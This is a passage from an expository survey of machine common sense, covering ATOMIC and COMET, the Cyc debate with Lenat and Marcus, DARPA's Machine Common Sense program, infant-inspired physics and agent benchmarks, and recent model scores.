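A stored graph has no answer for an event that nobody entered, so Sap and colleagues trained neural networks to answer for new events. In each network, an encoder turned the words of the event into a list of numbers, and a decoder turned those numbers into an answer, one word at a time. The researchers trained the networks on 80 percent of the events and held back 10 percent for the final test. They kept all events that began with the same two main words in the same group, so that the test would not contain near-copies of the training events.

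For 100 of the test events, each network design produced its ten most likely answers per relation, and five workers marked the ones they thought valid. With nine separate networks, one per relation, an average of 45.3 percent of the answers were marked valid. The best design, which shared one encoder among the relations about voluntary acts and another among the rest, averaged 47.9 percent. The comparable figure for the crowd's own answers was 86.2 percent, but the test was harder for the networks because they had to give ten answers every time, while people could stop when they had nothing sensible left to add.

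Many of the answers were good. The best network predicted that a person needs to buy ingredients and turn on the oven before baking bread. But when PersonX leaves without PersonY, its predictions for PersonY included crying, having a good time and being killed.

### How COMET works

The networks of 2018 had to learn how to form a sensible phrase largely from ATOMIC itself. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, started instead from a language model that could already write English. Their method has four steps:

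1. Take GPT, an early OpenAI language model that had already learned to predict the next word in a large body of text.
2. Write each triple as a single string with its start first, then its relation, then its end. One example is "PersonX goes to the mall", xIntent, "to buy clothes".
3. Give the model the start and the relation, and adjust it so that it assigns a higher probability to the end that the crowd supplied. Further training of this kind on a narrower task is called fine-tuning.
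4. After about 710,000 such triples, give the model a new event and a relation, and let it write the end.

The adjustments in step 3 make this quantity as small as possible:

`L = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)`

Here xₜ is the word at position t, and P is the probability the model gives that word based on all the earlier ones. (The units are actually tokens, which may be parts of words.) The sum covers only the words at the end of the triple. Suppose the model gives "to" a probability of 0.5, then "buy" 0.4, then "clothes" 0.1. The whole phrase has probability 0.02, and L is about 3.9. If training raises the probability of "clothes" to 0.5, the phrase has probability 0.1 and L falls to about 2.3.

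Workers rated the answers as before. When COMET gave ten answers per question, they accepted an average of 56.5 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for the same network without its earlier training on text. When COMET gave only its likeliest answer, they accepted 77.5 percent, which is within nine points of the crowd. Part of that increase arises because the right answer is often that nobody else is affected. "None" can appear only once in a list of ten, so the other nine answers are then wrong.

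Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on 100,000 ConceptNet triples, and judges accepted 91.7 percent of its answers. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the test used the triples with ConceptNet's highest confidence scores and about 41 percent of what COMET produced was already in its training data.

### What came from the crowd and what came from text

COMET's answers draw on both the crowd's triples and the text used to pretrain GPT. The only training triple about mangoes was that they are used for salsa, yet COMET classified a mango as a fruit. The version without pretraining classified it as a spice, so the correct answer must have come from GPT's pretraining. Pretraining also reduced the amount of crowd data needed. By automatic measures, a pretrained network fine-tuned on a tenth of ATOMIC did about as well as one trained from scratch on all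 of it.

Only about 10 percent of COMET's answers about events contained a phrase that was absent from the training data. In the rest, COMET reused a phrase from the crowd's answers for an event that was new to it. ATOMIC alone can't do this, but the ability consists mostly of choosing well among reactions and motives already in the training data.

This complicates the argument from reporting bias. A model trained on many texts can still learn much of what people leave out of any one of them, provided something prompts the model to state it. Training on ATOMIC may have helped GPT recognize the kind of question as much as it helped it learn the answers.

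### When the language model replaced the crowd

Two later studies from the same circle of researchers tested that possibility. *(Comet-) Atomic 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) enlarged the graph to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, adding physical facts such as what objects are for. Judges accepted 91.3 percent of a sample, compared with 88.6 percent for ConceptNet and 41.7 percent for TransOMCS, which a program had extracted from text.

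They then compared how well two models answered new questions. COMET was now built on a language model called BART and trained on the new graph. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was given only a few examples of each relation. In this 2021 comparison, judges accepted 84.5 percent of COMET's answers and 73.0 percent of GPT-3's, although GPT-3 had more than 430 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

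West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, removed the crowd from most of the process. They gave GPT-3 sample events and had it write new events and then the inferences, producing about 6.5 million triples. Judges accepted 78.5 percent of a sample, compared with 86.8 percent for ATOMIC 2020. People's only remaining job was to label about 10,000 of the triples as acceptable or not, and a second network learned from those labels to discard bad triples. Its strictest setting kept 2.5 million triples, and judges accepted 96.4 percent of them. A COMET model trained on the filtered graph gave better answers than GPT-3, though it was about a hundredth of the size.

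That result changed the economics of the field. Lenat, Singh and Sap had all assumed that people must write common sense down because machines did not have it. In West's experiment, the machine wrote more of it than the crowd had, and people were useful mainly for judging what it wrote.

It is less clear how such a graph can still help a language model. Both studies used GPT-3, which is long out of date, so the twelve-point advantage for crowd answers may not apply to current models. A graph can still be used to train a small, cheap model, and people can read and correct it, which they cannot do with a network's parameters. The 2025 proposal for a community-built knowledge resource lists gaps in language models' knowledge among the reasons to build a new one, but it does not measure how much a graph like ATOMIC would improve a current model.

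### Choi's case against logic

In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) gives the general argument for working in language. People shown a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel conclude at once that one is chasing the other and that the second is afraid. Either conclusion could be wrong, since the monsters might be practising a dance. Choi thinks a system that accepts only what must be true would rarely reach such conclusions. She also argues that no fixed set of logical terms will cover the unlimited number of possible concepts, and that nobody knows how to produce the terms and rules automatically. Adding probabilities to a small set of rules does not supply the missing ones.

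Her point about certainty applies to strict deduction but not to Cyc, whose engine weighs arguments for and against conclusions that hold only by default. Her point about scale is harder to answer. Cyc's staff have to notice that a term is missing before they can add it, whereas COMET accepts any phrase a user types.

Choi's main example is a reply to Marcus, who had criticised the common sense of language models. Given "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", COMET inferred that Gary wants to start a fire, although ATOMIC has nothing about stacking kindling. COMET also inferred that Gary first needed to get a lighter. Choi counts both answers as correct. The second suits people who light fires in general, but Gary has matches and does not need a lighter.

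The training objective helps explain such slips. It scores each triple separately, so it does not penalise answers that contradict each other or the event. It also does not distinguish a true answer from one that workers often give. Some of COMET's other outputs were odd, such as "your finger" as the location of a finger, or the claim that people who spoil somebody rotten intend to be mean.

If a program feeds one of COMET's answers back in as the next event, errors build up, as they do in Cyc's long chains. If each step is right 77.5 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three steps would be right about 47 percent of the time. COMET also gives no reasons for its answers, so a user cannot find the step that failed by reading an argument, as a Cyc user can.

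Human judges may accept an answer that a program should not rely on. For example, an annotator accepted COMET's inference that a person who eats red meat gets fat. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Communications of the ACM that it is hard to draw a clear line between the rough generalisations of common sense and "ones that are just bad stereotypes".

### The reply from Cyc's side

Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper centres on the difference between plausible and correct answers. They report that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They argue that language models mostly remember and repeat, and do little reasoning. Cyc, by contrast, can use general rules about people and their bodies to work out how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, a fact no volunteer or paid worker would ever enter.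 They also criticise knowledge graphs, calling restricted notations of that kind "baby-talk".

That criticism applies only partly to ATOMIC. Its nodes are free text, so one could contain "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to attack". But no rule can pick out the hopes and beliefs inside the phrase and draw separate conclusions from them, which CycL is designed to allow.

The paper does not ask anyone to choose Cyc over language models. It proposes several ways to combine them:

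- Cyc could check a language model's statements and reject false ones.
- It could derive millions or billions of statements that are true by default, as training text for future models.
- It could draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the model to put into English.
- It could supply the reasons and sources behind an answer.
- In the other direction, a language model could translate English into CycL and so help Cyc to grow.

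The proposal about training text uses COMET's method, with Cyc replacing the crowd as the source of knowledge. Reporting bias is another reason for the proposal, because Cyc's staff have spent decades writing down what other writers leave out.

A project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic shows how the combination might work. It started from statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of them meaningless. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. If that chain was correct, the patients would also have a slightly raised level of a form of vitamin D, which the researchers could look up in their records. This is reasoning to the best explanation, which Choi says is beyond the usual scope of formal logic.

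The plan's weak point is translation from English into CycL, Cyc's formal language. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc often understands English too poorly, lacks broad or deep enough knowledge, and runs too slowly. Yet Cyc can check a model's English only after it has been translated into CycL. When Cycorp asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris, the resulting formula treated the date as the one who touched it. Lenat and Marcus hoped that such garbled translations might still give Cyc a useful starting point. Later models may well do better, but the paper includes no test of the full loop.

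It also gives no test scores for Cyc. Its evidence against language models is a handful of errors by 2023 chatbots, and it does not compare Cyc with them on the same set of questions. COMET's researchers, by contrast, published both its failures and its success rates, so outsiders know roughly how often it is wrong.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes its list of requirements largely from Lenat and Marcus and agrees with them that language models remain untrustworthy. But it describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that its closed nature may be why its philosophy never spread through AI research. The paper turns to a different logical method, goal-directed reasoning, which starts from the question and works back to the facts that would support an answer.

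## DARPA's Machine Common Sense program: learning from experience and from the Web

In October 2018, eight months after AI2 announced Project Alexandria, DARPA invited proposals for its Machine Common Sense program. The program was part of AI Next, a $2 billion campaign, according to Route Fifty's *Can common sense be built into AI?* (2018). David Gunning, the program's manager, explained in a concept paper why he thought the earlier projects had fallen short.

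### Gunning's criticism of the older projects

In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) called Cyc impressive for the range of its knowledge and the sophistication of its reasoning, but wrote that after 35 years it had "not achieved the goal of providing a generally useful commonsense service". He blamed this mainly on the brittleness of symbolic logic. A symbol either applies or does not, while human concepts have imprecise boundaries, and users' questions seldom match the ontology's exact symbols. Developers also had to adapt the ontology to each application and found such a large system hard to understand.

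Gunning grouped Open Mind and ConceptNet with programs that extract facts from the Web. His main example was NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which had been reading web pages around the clock since January 2010. Its builders gave it a few hundred categories and relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. By 2018 it had collected 120 million beliefs, such as that the Maple Leafs had won the Stanley Cup. Gunning thought such collections were too ambiguous and inconsistent to support much beyond looking up a stored answer. That judgment is a little unfair to ConceptNet, whose spreading activation finds connections nobody entered, but ConceptNet does not derive conclusions the way Cyc does.

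Cyc's defenders can answer part of Gunning's criticism. Cyc's rules hold only by default and within a context, so they are less rigid than he suggests. This handles exceptions to a rule, but not vague concepts, such as whether a stool with a low back is a chair. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, observe that systems trained on huge amounts of data are brittle in the same way, failing just outside their training, and give self-driving cars as an example. Gunning's point about adapting the ontology is harder to answer, because Cycorp's staff write new terms and new reasoners for new customers.

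### Does common sense depend on perception?

Gunning thought the most critical missing piece might be concepts grounded in perception. He drew on a psychological theory that human concepts are built from memories of seeing and doing. According to this theory, when you think of a door you probably imagine one you often open, and the neurons that move your arm become slightly active. If someone asks whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, you run a quick mental simulation. Gunning acknowledged that AI researchers disagreed about how much this matters.

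Getting a particular sofa around the bend in a particular staircase would be a better example for his case than the elephant. A program that knows the usual sizes of elephants and doorways can answer the elephant question by comparing two numbers, and Cyc's staff could write that rule. The sofa question depends on shapes and angles that nobody could list in advance, so some kind of simulation seems necessary, although it could run on measurements, without any senses. Other common sense, such as knowing that a verdict comes before a sentence or how many thumbs Lincoln's ancestors had, does not seem to require a mental picture. The argument is therefore most convincing for objects, space and movement.

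*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports how LaMDA, a text-only Google language model, responded to tasks taken from experiments with children. On the perception tasks, it performed at chance overall. It did well when a single object moved behind a curtain, but poorly when objects were added or removed behind it, which five-month-olds can follow. The paper suggests that this kind of understanding may require visual information. Results from one early model can't settle this, and LaMDA's success with the single object shows that a model can learn something about hidden objects from text.

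### Two tracks and their targets

DARPA split the program between these two sorts of common sense. In its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), it asked one group of teams for models with the abilities of an 18-month-old child. The models had to cope with objects, places and agents (people, animals and anything else that pursues goals). Some psychologists believe infants have a separate system for each of these from very early on. Teams could build such knowledge in or have the model learn everything, and they could use symbols, probabilities or neural networks.

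The second group was to build a repository that could answer questions about everyday life as well as an average American adult in 2018. Gunning compared this to a research librarian who reads the Web. But the call allowed any combination of manual construction, extraction from text, machine learning and crowdsourcing, so a team could have written every assertion by hand, as Cyc's staff do.

The program was to last four years from June 2019, with these targets:

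| Year | Predicting events | Learning about something new | Solving problems | Question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

The three middle columns give the share of infant milestones on which a model had to match human performance. The last column gives the share of questions it had to answer correctly in each of five question sets from AI2. DARPA did not intend to cut off teams that missed a target.

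### Testing for surprise

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. Babies look longer at an event that breaks the normal rules of the world, a method called violation of expectation. Moore, Oakes and colleagues, in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the program's evaluators adapted it for machines. One of their tests works like this:

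1. Two screens rise to show that nothing is behind them, and then come down again.
2. A green cylinder slides across the room and passes behind the first screen.
3. In the plausible film, it appears in the gap, passes behind the second screen and comes out on the far side. In the implausible film the gap stays empty, yet the cylinder still comes out from behind the second screen.
4. The program reports whether each film is plausible.

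A program that only checks whether the cylinder goes in at one side and comes out at the other will accept both films. To reject the second, it has to predict that a hidden object will keep moving along a continuous path.

The program's first evaluation came from Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*. They made films in groups of four to test whether a computer program understands that objects continue to exist when hidden. Each film begins with one or two objects, which a screen briefly hides, and ends with one or two objects. The number stays the same in two of the films and changes in the other two, which is impossible. All four reuse the same images, so a computer program can't find the impossible films by looking for an odd frame.

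The program gives each film a plausibility score P. Riochet and colleagues then calculate the share of groups it gets wrong:

`L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ P(possible films in group i) < P(impossible films in group i) ]`

Each P is the total score of the films of that kind, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. If the possible films score 0.9 and 0.6 and the impossible ones 0.8 and 0.5, the totals are 1.5 and 1.3, so the group counts as correct. A stricter measure compares films across all the groups.

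Riochet and colleagues tested neural networks that had learned from 21 hours of animated film in which nothing impossible happened. The best network got 7 percent of groups wrong when an object appeared or vanished in plain view, but 52 percent when this happened behind a screen, no better than guessing. On the stricter measure, its error rates were 37 percent in plain view and 50 percent behind a screen. Paid adults, who rated one film at a time, had error rates of 18 and 30 percent. Their error rate rose to 47 percent when an object's path broke behind a screen, so passing an infant's milestone on these films could be hard even for adults.

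### A hand-built model beats the learners

Another of the program's evaluation teams tested expectations about agents. In one task from *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), films show a small shape moving eight times to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places. Infants expect the shape to go to the same object in its new place, and are surprised if it goes to the other object in the old place. The surprising film looks more like the earlier ones, so a program that relies on appearance will pick the wrong film as the surprising one.

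Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, solved most of these tasks with DARPA's money and very little learning. They wrote into their model that agents have preferences, choose goals they can reach and tend to take short routes. The model works backwards from what an agent does to what it probably wants. The chance that an agent in situation s takes action a is:

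`π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′))`

Here Q is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, and β measures how efficient the agent is. Suppose the agent has two possible first steps, one leading to a route that costs 4 and the other to a route that costs 6. With β = 0 the agent chooses between them at random. With β = 1 it takes the first route 88 percent of the time, and with β = 3 almost always. After eight films the model has a good estimate of β and of which object the agent prefers, and it marks a ninth film as implausible if the film fits those estimates badly.

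| What the program must expect | Hand-built model | Best of three learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer particular objects | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| Different agents have different preferences | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| An agent may settle for what it can reach | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| Agents use tools only when they need them | 98.5% | 79.9% |
| Agents take efficient routes | 96.0% | 88.8% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. One of the learned models scored only 26.3 percent on the first task, as expected if it relied on appearances.

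This is the program's best evidence for Lenat's side of the argument, because knowledge that people had written down did better than knowledge learned from examples. But the model's world was tiny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the positions of the shapes directly and wrote the rules for movement, keys and locks by hand. They acknowledge that this work grows as the environment becomes more realistic, which is also Cyc's difficulty. Their model also reasons with probabilities, which Lenat had given up because his staff were inventing the numbers, but it estimates most of the important ones from its observations.

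### What the program reported

In June 2022, DARPA (2022) announced results from robots trained only in simulation. A hand with several fingers picked up unfamiliar objects with more than 93 percent success, compared with 78 percent for existing methods. Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked on a treadmill for several minutes with loads such as sloshing liquid; before the training, it had fallen over at once. A four-legged robot from Berkeley adapted its gait to changing ground. These skills are useful and fit Gunning's emphasis on doing, but the results are not scores on the infant milestones.

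Moore and colleagues reported interim results from the films the same year. On plausible films, the systems did better when nothing hid the object. They also did better with objects that moved in a straight line than with tossed ones. All the systems mistook plausible scenes for implausible ones more often than the reverse. That may be a weakness of measuring surprise by prediction error, since an unfamiliar event is also hard to predict. The evaluators deliberately included shapes and movements that the teams could not generate for training.

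Moore and colleagues did not publish scores for individual systems. They expected to have about 40 tests by the program's end in 2024. Moore's later talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, offered a post-mortem that included weaknesses in AI found during the program, but the talk's announcement contains no figures. DARPA's *MCS* page describes the program's aims and gives no results, so it is unclear whether any team reached 80 percent of the prediction milestones.

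### The question sets

The question sets had a clearer outcome. One had questions about what would happen next in a scene described in words, and another used scenes shown in pictures. The other three covered physical tasks, social life, and the most likely explanation for some observations. In the versions AI2 eventually published, the questions about explanations and physical tasks had two answer choices each, so a program could meet DARPA's first-year target on them by guessing.

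Only the first set, SWAG, was ready when DARPA published its call on 19 October 2018. Eight days earlier, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google had released BERT, a language model that scored 86.3 percent on SWAG. A learned system had passed the fourth-year target for SWAG before the program began.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had made SWAG, investigated how BERT chose the right endings. When they showed it only the possible endings, without the description of the scene, its accuracy fell from 86.7 to 74.8 percent, so it could often find the right ending without the description. A program had written the wrong endings, and they evidently differed in style from the real ones. In 2019 the researchers released a harder set, HellaSwag, on which BERT scored 47 percent and people nearly 96.

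Language models soon did well on the harder set. In March 2021, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at AI2 published results for UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on several sets of common-sense questions. It scored 93.9 percent on HellaSwag, 87.3 on questions about explanations, 90.1 on physical tasks and 83.2 on social life. It had therefore passed 80 percent on all four kinds of written question two years ahead of DARPA's schedule. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, about the same as people.

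DARPA had asked for a repository of knowledge, but a trained network met the target for written questions without one. In 2022, researchers on the second track were nevertheless building a symbolic knowledge base that a machine would write. West and colleagues had already tried this approach with GPT-3.

### Learning from film, and the newest scores

Gunning had also pointed to research from 2016 in which a network learned from unlabelled video. Predicting every pixel of the next frame had proved too difficult, so the network predicted its own internal summary of the frame. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a later system of this kind, Meta's V-JEPA. One network turns video into lists of numbers, and a second predicts the numbers for a hidden part of the video. At test time, the distance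 between the predicted and actual numbers is the measure of surprise.

V-JEPA identified which of two videos showed an impossible event 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, the test from the program's first evaluation. It scored 66 and 62 percent on two other tests inspired by infant research. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire knowledge of objects without having it built in. The result supports Gunning's bet on learning from experience, but the researchers chose the length of video that gave the best score for each system and each kind of event. V-JEPA also did no better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

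Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which could process video but had learned mainly from text, scored close to chance in the same study, so access to images was evidently not enough. Four months later, *IntPhys 2* (2025) presented more complex scenes, on which most models scored at chance and people were almost perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) uses that test and suggests that watching may not be enough.

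Other researchers have put questions about physical situations to general-purpose models, among them *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), *WorldBench* (2026), *PhysicsMind* (2026) and *TriPhysBench* (2026).

| Date | Model | Subject | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | space, time and other physics | 55.6% | *Cosmos-Reason1* |
| March 2025 | OpenAI o1 | space, time and other physics | 59.9% | *Cosmos-Reason1* |
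| January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | motion, support and similar concepts | 49.7% | *WorldBench* |
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | centre of mass; levers | 70% on each | *PhysicsMind* |
| January 2026 | o4-mini | Newton's first law | 85% | *PhysicsMind* |
| November 2026 | Gemini-3.6-Flash | physics problems | 0.50 out of 1 | *TriPhysBench* |

The rows in the table are not directly comparable. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on PhysicsMind, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.7 percent on WorldBench was only slightly better than chance. TriPhysBench requires worked solutions, which take more than common sense. Stronger models were available by December 2026, so the table probably understates what AI can now do. Still, the models in the table had much more trouble with physical scenes than earlier models had with AI2's written questions.

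Robotics researchers have adapted the infant experiments. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) describes tests in which a robot watches an object disappear into one of several hiding places and then has to retrieve it.

### Where Cyc stands on these tests

Running Cyc on the films would require adding a vision system to describe them in CycL. The written questions would also need translating into CycL, a step Lenat and Marcus admitted was a weak point. Neither Gunning nor Brachman and Levesque give a score for Cyc on any of these tests.

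Cycorp contributed a set of questions, CycIC, to AI2's public leaderboards. UNICORN, a language model, scored 94.0 percent on it in 2021. However, multiple-choice questions do not test the long arguments that Cyc's makers built it for.

Brachman and Levesque doubt that a high score would prove much for either side. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge to achieve practical goals. They compare Cyc to a "fancy calculator" because a person chooses the question and the system has no goals for which it could use the answer. They expected DARPA's repository to have the same limitation and thought the track that learns from experience was more promising. They also wanted to keep the knowledge that Cyc's staff had written, as one part of a larger system that would decide when to use it.
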